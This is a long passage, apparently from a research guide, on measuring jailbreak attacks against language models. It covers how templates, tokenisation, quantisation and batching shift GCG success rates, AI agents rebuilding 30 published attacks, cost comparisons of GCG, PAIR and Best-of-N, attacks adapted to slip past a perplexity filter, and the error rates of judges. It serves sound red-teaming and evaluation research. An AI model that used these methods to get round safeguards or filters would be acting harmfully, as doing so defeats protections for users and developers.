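Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six set-ups that a careful researcher might have chosen. They tested the model's response at each of 250 search steps and counted a prompt as broken if any response succeeded. Their reference set-up used Meta's recommended template, a strict filter against invalid tokens, and BF16, a common 16-bit number format. The ASR was 77%. The default template in Hugging Face's library raised it to 85%. With Meta's template and the filter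 from nanoGCG, a popular version of the attack, the ASR was 78%. Allowing characters outside the basic English set gave 73%, and storing the model's weights as 8-bit integers gave 71%. Leaving out the system message cut the ASR to 47%.

Each of these figures comes from the first 100 prompts in HarmBench, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The 30-point drop without the system message is much too large for that. A researcher who forgot the message would have reported a considerably more robust model. The other five figures are less clear. If all five set-ups had the same true success rate, a spread as wide as 71% to 85% would still occur about 16% of the time. (This treats the runs as independent. They shared their prompts, so a comparison prompt by prompt might detect smaller differences.)

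The paper also describes the 8-bit model's ASR as 14 points lower, but that is relative to the run that used Hugging Face's template. When only the number format changed, the difference was 6 points, which is well within the noise. The experiment therefore shows that the system message matters but leaves the effect of the other settings uncertain. This makes it hard to compare a new attack with a published figure, because an 8-point lead over another team's GCG result could come from the template, chance or a better attack.

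Some templates also insert the current date, so the same script gives the model a slightly different input each day, and the researcher's code doesn't show the change. The effect on an ASR is probably small in most cases, but it is easy to avoid by fixing the date or saving the exact tokens the model received.

### A missing space

Llama 2 starts each response with a whitespace token, but the standard software does not add this token to the attacker's target. GCG tries to make the model begin its response with the target. If the target begins directly with a word, GCG first has to stop the model from producing the whitespace token, which is much harder than replacing one ordinary word with another.

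Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake on Llama-2-7B, again with 100 prompts. After 250 steps, the ASR was 91% with the whitespace token in the right place and 63% without it. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 28 points. The mistake is also hard to notice, because the software removes the space when it turns the response back into text. They advise researchers to compare the response with the target token by token.

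A robust model, a weak search or a misplaced space could each explain the very low success rates that some papers report for GCG on Llama-2.

### Prompts that nobody can type

GCG works directly on tokens, so it can find sequences that no typed text would produce. For example, a model's vocabulary might have one token for "unlock" and separate tokens for "un" and "lock". GCG may find an attack that uses "un" followed by "lock". But when a user types those letters, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) produces the single token "unlock", so the model receives a different input and the attack may fail.

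Most attack software tests whether an adversarial suffix is valid by converting its tokens to text and back again, and discards the suffix if the tokens change. This check can miss tokens that merge at the edges of the suffix, where it meets the request or the template. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for jailbreak research, tokenises the entire conversation at once to catch these cases. Across 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidate prompts, it rejected 56.4% of candidates, against 54.7% for nanoGCG's filter. It caught extra invalid sequences in 94% of the runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older filters were invalid.

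The 94% does not mean that nearly all earlier GCG results were wrong, because the extra rejections come to about four of the 250 candidates in an average run, and an invalid candidate inflates the ASR only if the run had no valid success. In the comparison on Llama-3.1, the ASR was 77% with the strict filter and 78% with nanoGCG's. The filter matters more when a researcher presents one particular prompt as a threat to a deployed chatbot. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can enter any tokens they like, so the filter matters less under that threat model.

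### Compressed models

Researchers with limited hardware often use *quantised* models, which store each weight in fewer bits. *Chasing Shadows* tested three open-weight models at several levels of compression with the same secret-key attacks. Leak rates did not change consistently with compression. Llama 3.1 8B leaked the key in 32% of attempts at 2 bits per weight, 10% at 8 bits and 21% without compression. Ollama's version of Llama 2 7B leaked it least often at 2 bits, possibly because such heavy compression makes it hard for the model to repeat a key at all.

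The source of the compressed files can matter more than the number of bits. CodeLlama 7B at 8 bits had an ASR of 14% in Ollama's version and 63% in the version from another distributor, TheBloke. The uncompressed versions were almost equal, at 18% and 19%. "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit" therefore does not adequately identify a model. Readers also cannot correct for compression afterwards, because it raised the ASR in some cases and lowered it in others.

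### Why greedy decoding can give two answers

Greedy decoding often gives different responses to the same prompt, although it should give the same one every time. This happens because computers round the results of their calculations, and the rounded result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

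Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that outputs usually change between runs because of *batching*. A server handles several requests together, and its software divides long sums into parts differently depending on how many requests there are. That number depends on how busy the server is, which users can neither see nor control. A researcher can cause the same differences on her own machine by changing how many prompts she runs at once. The paper also shows that it is mostly wrong to blame the graphics processor (GPU) for adding up the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish, though this is a common explanation. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time.

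Such small errors matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the model continues each response from different text, and the two responses can become very different.

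They ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in BF16, accuracy on three mathematics and programming tests had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was at most 0.25 points. The variation was larger for models that reason at length before answering, and reached 9 points for one model on a mathematics competition. That test has only 30 problems, however, so each problem is worth more than 3 points.

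Changing the number format has a similar effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16, another 16-bit format, on the same hardware. Between 49% and 100% of prompts got different responses, depending on the model and test. But different text often led to the same result. In a programming test, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical answers with both formats for only 26% of the problems, yet the pass-or-fail result was the same for 98%. On a test of school mathematics, however, 19% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

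### How often refusals change

An ASR depends on whether the model refuses, and batching seems to have little effect on refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) under different batch conditions. According to an automatic scorer, the verdict changed on 0.51% of the safety tests. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Many of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%, although it rests on one person's reading.

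Across 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Even the highest rate would change only two or three verdicts in a set of 100 prompts, which is far less than the sampling uncertainty with so few prompts. Changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the reverse (159 against 81), so batching did not generally make the models less safe.

An attack that searches for a prompt could be more sensitive to rounding errors than a fixed set of prompts. At each step, GCG compares hundreds of candidates and keeps the best. If two are nearly tied, a rounding error could change which one it keeps, and therefore the rest of the search. These studies did not measure that effect, so it is safest to repeat such searches several times.

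A programming fault can change a model's responses more than rounding does. Prompts in a batch usually differ in length, so the software pads the shorter ones. *AdversariaLLM* found that, with such batches, Hugging Face's standard function produced responses that differed from those to the same prompts run singly by far more than rounding would explain. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 19% of batched responses matched the single-run reference over 256 tokens, compared with 71% when using the toolbox's own function.

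The toolbox also compared how many tokens matched on average before the responses diverged, on six models. (These averages seem to leave out complete matches, because 71% complete matches alone would put the average above 180 tokens.) The new function increased the average for five models and slightly reduced it for Phi-3-mini. The largest change was on R2D2, the defended model released with HarmBench. Its batched responses had differed from the reference almost from the first token, but with the new function they agreed for about 110 tokens. Anyone who tested R2D2 in batches with the standard function may have judged rather different text from what the model writes when given one prompt at a time.

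### When exact repetition is worth the cost

Researchers can now avoid much of this variation. Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the verdict had appeared to change, using vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The verdict changed in 22 of them with vLLM's ordinary settings, but in none with a setting that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in SGLang, another serving program. Researchers can also use 32-bit calculations, though Du and colleagues found that these made responses 38% slower on one GPU.

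Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers with enough compute sample responses at random over many runs and report the average with error bars. For greedy decoding, they recommend 32-bit calculations. Random sampling suits most robustness research better, because a single response can miss rare harmful answers. Exact repetition is most useful for finding bugs and for checking one disputed result.

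It is also worth repeating a small part of the experiment with a different template, number format or batch size. If a new attack beats an old one only with a particular template, the researcher should not claim that the new attack is better in general.

### What happened when AI agents rebuilt 30 attacks

Documentation matters most when someone else has to rebuild an attack. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang and colleagues had AI agents do this. One agent read a paper and wrote a detailed plan, and a second turned the plan into code. A third compared the code with the plan line by line and sent it back for correction if they differed. The team then ran the finished attack on the original paper's prompts and target model, using its judge where feasible.

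The agents took 28 minutes per attack on average. They had the original code for 22 of the 30 attacks and only the paper for the other eight. The average gap of 5.7 points from the published ASR, mentioned earlier, ignores direction. With direction included, the gaps ran from −16 to +20 and averaged only +0.26, because attacks that did too well offset attacks that did too badly. (Three of the printed gaps don't match the ASRs beside them, but correcting them barely changes the averages.)

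A gap of 5.7 points is not much larger than chance would produce. Two runs of the same attack on separate samples of 100 prompts would typically differ by four to six points if the attack's true success rate were between 50% and 85%. Using the same prompts for both runs should reduce the difference. Chance does not explain the largest gaps.

The repairs also raised the average, because only attacks that scored well below their published results received them. Six attacks fell more than 10 points short, and a further agent's repairs cut their average shortfall from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without these repairs, the average over all 30 attacks would have been roughly 1.5 points below the published results instead of slightly above. Attacks that scored well above their published results, such as SATA-MLM, were left unchanged. SATA-MLM reached 88% against a published 68%, partly because the rebuilt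 version retried more, so it may be a stronger attack than the original and therefore a poor reproduction of it.

Access to code improved the results. The eight attacks rebuilt from the paper alone fell short of the published figures by about 4.5 points on average, while the other 22 exceeded them by about 2. In a more direct test, the agents rebuilt five attacks both ways. The average ASR was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the papers. The typical benefit is probably smaller, because the team chose some of the five for the large gains they had shown. Code added only about 5 points for EquaCode, which is little more than a prompt template, but 49 points for GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack.

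A reconstruction's result depends on the agents as well as on the paper. When the team replaced the planning agent's model with Kimi K2.5, the rebuilt GTA's score fell from 100% to 46%. Without a planning agent, it reached 94%. A failed reconstruction is weak evidence that the original result was wrong, because the agent may have misunderstood the paper.

A successful reconstruction is limited evidence too. Several attacks had published success rates close to 100%, which two rather different versions of a strong attack could both reach. Fang and colleagues checked for this by comparing the code of four rebuilt attacks with the originals. They found only small differences, but four is a small share of 30. More importantly, matching a published number does not make it valid, because a faithful reconstruction with the same judge repeats that judge's mistakes. In three cases, the team replaced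 human judges with GPT-4o, which makes even a match harder to interpret.

### What to release

A good release lets other people repeat the experiment and also recalculate the result without repeating it. Recalculating is often more useful because it takes little compute and remains possible after a provider withdraws the model. *AdversariaLLM* saves most of what recalculating requires in a readable file for each run, including every model response, every judge's score and the compute used in each step.

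| What to release | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Code for the attack, the defence and the evaluation | Find bugs, and settle details that the paper leaves out |
| Configuration, including model version, template, system message, number format, software versions, hardware, batch size and random seeds | Rerun the experiment, or change one setting at a time |
| The exact tokens the model received at each step | Detect inserted dates, missing spaces and sequences that nobody can type |
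| Every response, including refusals and failed attempts | Apply a better judge later, or recalculate the ASR for a different number of tries |
| Every verdict, listed by prompt and by judge | Compare two methods on the same prompts and calculate the uncertainty |

Saving only the responses judged successful would be a mistake. Other researchers could check them for false alarms, but they couldn't find harmful answers that the judge missed or calculate how often a prompt succeeds.

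Conferences can encourage these practices. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues note that some machine-learning conferences, including NeurIPS and ICLR, have begun to include reproducibility in their guidelines. They want such rules to be mandatory and written for each subfield, because researchers are less likely to take a general rule seriously if parts of it are unrealistic or irrelevant to their work. Jailbreak research is a clear case for separate rules, because a general rule to publish everything would require researchers to release working attacks and the harmful answers they produced.

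### How much attack text to publish

Fang and colleagues made their code public. In their impact statement, they acknowledge that the code could make known jailbreaks easier to misuse, and they call for responsible release practices but don't describe any. Their results help show what a researcher would gain and lose by withholding code.

Withholding the code would not stop a capable attacker if the paper explains the method. The agents rebuilt eight of the attacks without the original code, and most of the rebuilt versions worked nearly as well as the published ones. GTA lost about half its success rate without the code, but an attacker may be satisfied with a method that works on half of all requests. A researcher testing a defence against GTA can't use a version that is only half as strong, because the defence would look better than it is. In this case, withholding the code would hinder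 researchers more than attackers. The argument is weaker for attacks that are hard to describe in a paper, or for attackers without the skill or money to rebuild them.

Code is also less dangerous than some of the other material. A list of finished prompts that work on a current product requires no skill to use, and the responses may be worse, since they can contain weapon instructions. A researcher can publish the verdicts and the configuration in full but use *gated access* for the text of the prompts and responses, giving it only to people who explain why they need it. She can also publish a cryptographic hash of each withheld file, a short fingerprint that lets anyone who later gets access confirm that the file hasn't changed. However, someone has to decide who qualifies for access, and independent researchers without a well-known employer may find it harder to get.

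Telling the developer first and delaying publication makes sense for a proprietary product, because the developer can fix the weakness before others learn of it. But after the fix, nobody can repeat the attack on that product. Researchers should therefore save their evidence before they report the weakness, and afterwards ask the developer whether it retrained the model or added a filter. A delay achieves less for an open-weight model, since downloaded copies stay vulnerable.

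The dilemma largely disappears when a successful attack is harmless. The attacks in *Chasing Shadows* only had to extract a secret key, and the team published its code and data with complete instructions for repeating the experiments. A researcher who compares search algorithms on random tokens or hidden keys can usually do the same. The imagined researcher's requests concern fraud and weapons, so she might publish her code, settings and judges' verdicts, send the successful prompts to the developer, and share the responses only with people who want to check the verdicts.

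## Compare attacks at equal cost

Suppose the imagined researcher's rewriting attack has a higher attack success rate (ASR) than an older attack on the same prompts and model. Her attack may be better, or she may have given it more computing time. Image researchers could largely avoid this question by setting the same small limit on how much any attack could change each pixel.

Text has no useful equivalent, partly because, as *AdversariaLLM* points out, realistic attackers control nearly all of the input. A limit on changes would also not make attacks comparable, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of the time and computation an attack needs. Putting a request in the past tense changes a word or two and takes seconds. GCG adds about 20 tokens after a long search, and PAIR may reword the entire request within a few queries.

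Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues therefore recommend comparing either the success rates of two attacks at the same budget or the budgets they need to reach the same success rate. If both budget and success rate differ, the comparison is usually meaningful only when one attack succeeds more often on a smaller budget.

### Why counting passes is misleading

One common unit of cost is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. When a model with N parameters processes L tokens, this *forward pass* takes about

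2 × N × L FLOPs

because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. A *backward pass*, which computes gradients, takes about twice as many.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues give a rougher count for a single base prompt. By default, GCG runs 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each, which takes 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes. PAIR generates up to 60 prompts with its attacker model and 60 responses with the target. At 500 tokens each, that is up to 60,000 tokens, and each token takes one forward pass. By this count, GCG needs about four times as many forward passes as PAIR.

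But the passes differ in size. GCG processes a whole candidate in each pass, while PAIR's models process only one new token, because the software normally stores its results for the earlier ones. If all models have 7 billion parameters and a GCG candidate has 100 tokens, the costs are:

| | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes | 256,000 | 60,000 |
| Tokens per pass | 100 | 1 |
| FLOPs per pass | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.4 × 10^10 |
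| Total FLOPs | 3.6 × 10^17 | 8.4 × 10^14 |

GCG therefore costs about 430 times as much. Its backward passes add less than 1%.

The total for PAIR leaves out judging and prompt processing. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that its judge processed about 2,000 tokens per verdict. At that rate, sixty verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge would take 1.7 × 10^15 FLOPs, twice the compute used to generate all the text. Including them would cut the ratio to about 140. PAIR uses the verdicts to decide what to try next, so their compute belongs in its total, unlike that of a judge that only scores the final result for the researcher.

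### Queries, time, money and FLOPs

Researchers measure an attacker's effort in many ways. *Trading Inference Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) alone uses prompt length, queries, optimisation steps and the number of injections into a website, depending on the attack. The main measures answer different questions:

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | How visible the attack is to a provider | Computing on the attacker's own machine |
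| Wall time | How long the attacker has to wait | Differences in hardware and software |
| Money | What the attacker pays for computing or access | Usually the tools and expertise |
| FLOPs | Computing effort, whatever the hardware | Human work and ready-made prompts |
| Improbability of the text | Whether a filter for odd text would stop the prompt | Effort of any kind |

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for measuring attacks in FLOPs because very different attacks can then be compared on one scale. But FLOPs also rise with the size of the target model. In their tests, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break half of the prompts on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so much of the increase may come from the extra computation needed to run it rather than from greater resistance to the attack.

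Models of the same size are easier to compare. On Qwen3-4B, extra safety training raised the computing that PAIR needed to break half of the prompts by about 40%. It also made the model easier to break with GCG, whose ASR rose from 36% to 67%. These GCG runs lasted at most ten steps, so they say little about a full-length attack. (The absolute figures in the paper look too low. By its own formula, one verdict takes about 32 trillion FLOPs, but it reports breaking half of the prompts on one model with 8.2 trillion.)

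Cost in dollars is easier to interpret, but it depends on how the attacker searches. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. To save money, the attacker first tries each candidate on eight requests and runs the full test of 103 requests only if at least half of the eight succeed. This screening lowered the estimate from $719 to $102 for Grok 4.5 on chemical weapons and from about $6,200 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on cyberattacks, so Grok was cheaper to break with or without it.

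They describe these figures as a relative comparison, not an absolute price, because a real attacker may not have their tools. The estimates also leave out expertise. Of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with 385 of 500 combinations that experts had put together. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* tested more than 500 pairs of attackers and targets and found that more capable models are better attackers, so two teams that run PAIR with the same number of queries but different attacker models are not testing equally strong attacks.

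### A limit on improbable text

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, come closest to restoring a limit like the one on pixels. They allow any prompt that looks enough like ordinary text, and they count the FLOPs each attack spends. An *N-gram* is a run of N tokens, and they use pairs. *Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is. Their method works as follows:

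1. Count how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. A pair's probability is its count divided by the count of its first token. Adding one to every pair's count keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero.
2. Slide a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, with probabilities p₁ to p₇, and its perplexity is (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p₇)^(1/7).
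3. Set the limit at 38,276, which 99.9% of windows from ordinary text stay below.
4. Reject any prompt with a window above the limit.
5. Adapt each attack so that it searches only among the allowed prompts.

A single unlikely pair does not put a prompt over the limit. If six pairs each have a probability of one in 100 and the seventh has one in a billion, the perplexity is 1,000. If all seven have a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity rises to 100,000 and the filter rejects the prompt. The limit is the same for every target model, and checking a prompt only requires looking up the counts.

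The team tested five attacks on ten open-weight models with 300 HarmBench prompts. All the models had a cautious system message. The average ASRs were:

| Attack | How it works | No limit | Adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Puts the request in a human-written template and changes a suffix at random | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Uses gradients to choose a suffix | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves human-written jailbreaks | 22% | 19% |
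| PAIR | Has a language model rewrite the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Builds a fluent suffix token by token | 10% | 10% |

The filter stopped every unadapted PRS attack and nearly all unadapted GCG attacks. (The paper reports an average of 9% for filtered GCG, but its figures for the individual models average about 1%.) The adapted PRS prompts passed the filter and succeeded far more often than the attacks designed to be fluent. A researcher who tested only the original versions would have wrongly concluded that attacks need fluent text to get past the filter.

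Boreiko and colleagues conclude that searching over tokens works much better than having a language model write the attack. The PRS results support this strongly, but GCG's lead over AutoDAN is only five points. PRS also benefits from a template that somebody wrote beforehand, which the FLOP count leaves out. The team acknowledges that a stored list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as a zero-FLOP attack, and that the FLOP counts for PRS and AutoDAN understate the work behind them because both use prepared material. They argue that such material soon loses its value because developers patch against it. This is a reasonable answer for products, but it doesn't apply to copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

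Other studies rank the attacks differently. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* finds prompt-based attacks more efficient than optimisation. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5 7B, PAIR succeeded on half of the prompts with about a tenth of the compute that GCG needed. Against the Llama models in Boreiko's study, PAIR never succeeded on more than 15% of prompts. The studies used different target models, system messages and judges, so the reason for the disagreement is unclear. One plausible explanation is that rewriting prompts with little compute is enough to break weakly protected models but fails on better protected ones at any realistic compute budget. A ranking by compute may therefore hold only for the models a study tested.

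The limit also depends on which text counts as ordinary. The text collection is officially English only. The filter rejected 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, 29% in German translation and 69% in Finnish. This threat model therefore excludes many plainly worded Finnish requests.

### Separate the search from the sampling

GCG uses most of its compute to find a good prompt, while Best-of-N uses most of its compute to sample many responses. Suppose Best-of-N samples 10,000 responses of 500 tokens each from the same 7-billion-parameter model. Processing the prompts and generating the responses takes about 8 × 10^16 FLOPs. If a judge of the same size processes 2,000 tokens for each verdict, the total comes to 3.6 × 10^17 FLOPs, the same as for GCG.

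The two attacks would still look different to a defender. GCG needs the model's weights (or those of a similar model) and can finish its search before sending the target any prompts. Best-of-N needs no weights, but it sends 10,000 similar prompts, which a provider could notice and block. *AdversariaLLM* therefore records the compute used for search and sampling separately.

Search and sampling also scale differently as the attacker pursues more goals. A suffix like the one Zou and colleagues found works on many requests, so an attacker who reuses it searches only once but still has to sample for each request.

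A better prompt can also make each sample more likely to succeed. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance, and reached the same ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28 times faster. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) found that injecting an adversarial prompt can make success grow exponentially with the number of samples instead of polynomially.

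### Report a curve

Most papers report one point for each attack, usually the highest ASR the researchers could reach with their resources. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues object that this makes GCG look less efficient than it is, because researchers usually run it for its full default number of steps. In their Llama-2-7B test, described earlier, GCG reached 91% ASR in 250 steps, half the default, though it also used up to 250 responses per prompt.

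A curve of ASR against cost shows where extra effort stops being worthwhile. In Chen and colleagues' attack on a filtered Llama-3 model, described earlier, the ASR was 88.0% after 100 steps and 99.3% after 500. If every search runs to the end, the first 100 steps average about 114 steps per broken prompt. The next 400 break only another 11.3% of the prompts, averaging about 3,500 steps per additional broken prompt.

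Later attempts also brought smaller gains in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). TAP, a branching variant of PAIR, succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, and 247 of those successes came at the first step.

Some researchers prefer a single number that includes cost. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget per prompt by the ASR to get the cost per success. For Chen's attack, this would give 114 steps at the first point and 504 at the second, but these averages hide how many steps the last successes took. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) scores each success from 1 down to 0.8 as the number of extra queries grows. An attack that breaks every prompt but always uses its full budget would score 0.8, the same as one that breaks 80% of the prompts immediately and none of the rest. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success, harm and cost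 separately. Producing a curve takes little extra work if the researcher already saves and judges a response at every step.

### When to leave the attacker unlimited

If a developer claims that a defence stops jailbreaks, a tester needs only one working attack to disprove it. A compute budget meant to make comparisons fair could rule out that attack and let a weak defence pass. In one of Boreiko and colleagues' experiments, the adapted PRS attack reached an ASR of 62% on Llama 2 7B with their filter. It reached the same ASR with a second filter, which used Llama 2 itself to measure how improbable the text was, but the median compute rose from 5 × 10^16 to 2.3 × 10^17 FLOPs. A tester who stopped at 10^17 FLOPs would probably have rated the second filter as much stronger, which the team calls a false sense of robustness.

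Ehghaghi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that real attackers have limited resources, so a defence succeeds if it makes attacks too expensive, much as a cipher is secure if breaking it would take too long. This is a reasonable goal, but the measured cost of an attack is only an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest one. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker can cut the cost of a jailbreak by 78% to 91% just by screening candidates first. Developers who rely on attacks being expensive therefore need testers who try hard to make them cheaper.

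An equal compute budget is therefore right for deciding which of two attacks is more efficient, or which of two models takes more compute to break with a given attack. To find out whether a defence can be broken at all, testers should keep going for as long as their resources allow. The imagined researcher would plot her attack and the older one up to the same amount of compute, but set no such limit when she tests her filter. If she fails to break it, she should still report how much compute she used, because a failure after 10^18 FLOPs is better evidence for the filter than a failure after 10^15.

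## Decide whether the attack succeeded

A judge has to decide which responses count as successes, and a bigger attack budget usually produces more responses to judge. In the imagined experiment, two people read the responses. But Best-of-N can produce 10,000 responses to a single prompt, so researchers usually use a program or a language model as the judge, and its mistakes affect the measured attack success rate (ASR).

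Researchers have to choose what a judge should measure before they can say how often it is wrong. Some judges score whether the model complied, while others score whether the response is harmful, or whether it is correct and useful to the attacker. A model that agrees to explain how to build a weapon and then writes nonsense has complied without doing any harm. If it responds with insults instead, the response is offensive but doesn't help anyone build a weapon. Detailed instructions with one wrong step would count as compliant and harmful, though they might not work. Researchers who study harmful requests have to choose among these criteria, but others can avoid the choice by using goals that a program can check.

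### From refusal phrases to trained judges

The simplest automated judges search each response for phrases such as "I cannot help" and count anything without one as a success. At best they measure compliance, and they can both count failed attacks as successes and miss successful ones. The search that gave 96.0% for translated prompts counted many responses that only repeated the request. In another case cited by Chouldechova and colleagues, a phrase search gave a persuasion-based jailbreak an ASR of zero on every model, while a different judge gave it an ASR of up to 43%.

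Researchers then began to give a strong model such as GPT-4 written instructions for rating responses, and later trained models specially for the task. HarmBench's classifier, for instance, is a version of Llama 2 13B. Souly and colleagues built their StrongREJECT judge in two forms. One is a rubric that any capable language model can apply. The other is a small model, Gemma 2B, which they trained on the rubric's scores for about 15,000 responses. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

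score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. Every refusal scores 0, and so does a vague and implausible answer.

Five paid raters scored each of 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreaks and four models, so that judges could be compared against human ratings. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

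| Judge | Average score minus human score | Match with the human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, trained model | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Besides exaggerating, the phrase search tended to rank less harmful jailbreaks highly. The moderation filter's scores were off by 0.20 on average, about the same as those of PAIR's judge, but they were off by 0.76 on responses that people found at least partly harmful. The average is misleading because the filter rated nearly everything harmless, and most of the responses were in fact harmless.

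### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A convincing answer may still be wrong. A judge without expert knowledge can't tell a working procedure from a plausible one, and neither can most human raters. *The Jailbreak Tax* therefore measures correctness on questions with known answers. Its "tax" is the share of a model's accuracy that a jailbreak destroys, counting only the questions that the jailbroken model answers:

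tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. PAIR reduced its accuracy by a relative 91%, so only about 8% of the answers it gave were right. Many-shot jailbreaking barely lowered its accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and its relative TAP got answers to over 99% of maths questions reworded to sound dangerous, but some jailbreaks cut accuracy by up to 26%. Across attacks, how often a jailbreak got an answer was not clearly related to how much it reduced accuracy.

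PAIR was also among the most effective of 37 jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues scored with StrongREJECT. They used different models and tasks, but both results could be right if many of PAIR's answers are specific, convincing and wrong. The tax could also be high because PAIR's rewriting damages the question, although the team that measured the tax told the attacking model to change only the surrounding text.

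In that study, the tax on Llama 3.1 405B was about as high as on the smaller versions. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found instead that more capable models lost less accuracy. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them five multiple-choice science tests, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, but Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. Weaker models lost more partly because they often failed to decode questions that a jailbreak had disguised. Across all the models, the loss was larger on the test that needed the most reasoning (21.8%) than on the one that relied most on recall (12.0%).

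The two studies conflict less than they seem to. None of the 28 jailbreaks used a second model to rewrite the question, as PAIR does, so the Anthropic result doesn't show that stronger models avoid the largest loss found in the earlier study. Most of the 28 also fail against Anthropic's current safeguards, and the questions were harmless. But the strongest jailbreak, which did get past the safeguards, reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40%. Zhu, Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. Nor should a judge mark down jailbroken answers on the assumption that they are poor. Researchers have to measure the loss for the particular model, attack and kind of task.

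### How a judge's errors shift the result

Whatever the criterion, a judge can miss a real success or flag a failure as one. Let a be the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the criterion. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. With one response per prompt, flagged responses come from both groups, so

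expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can get different scores. An attack succeeds half the time on each, so a = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But its errors are different:

- On one model, it catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures. The expected ASR is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60.
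- On the other, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%. The expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.

The second model looks 14 percentage points safer. If a paper reported only the judge's accuracy, which is 80% for both models, readers would have no reason to doubt the difference.

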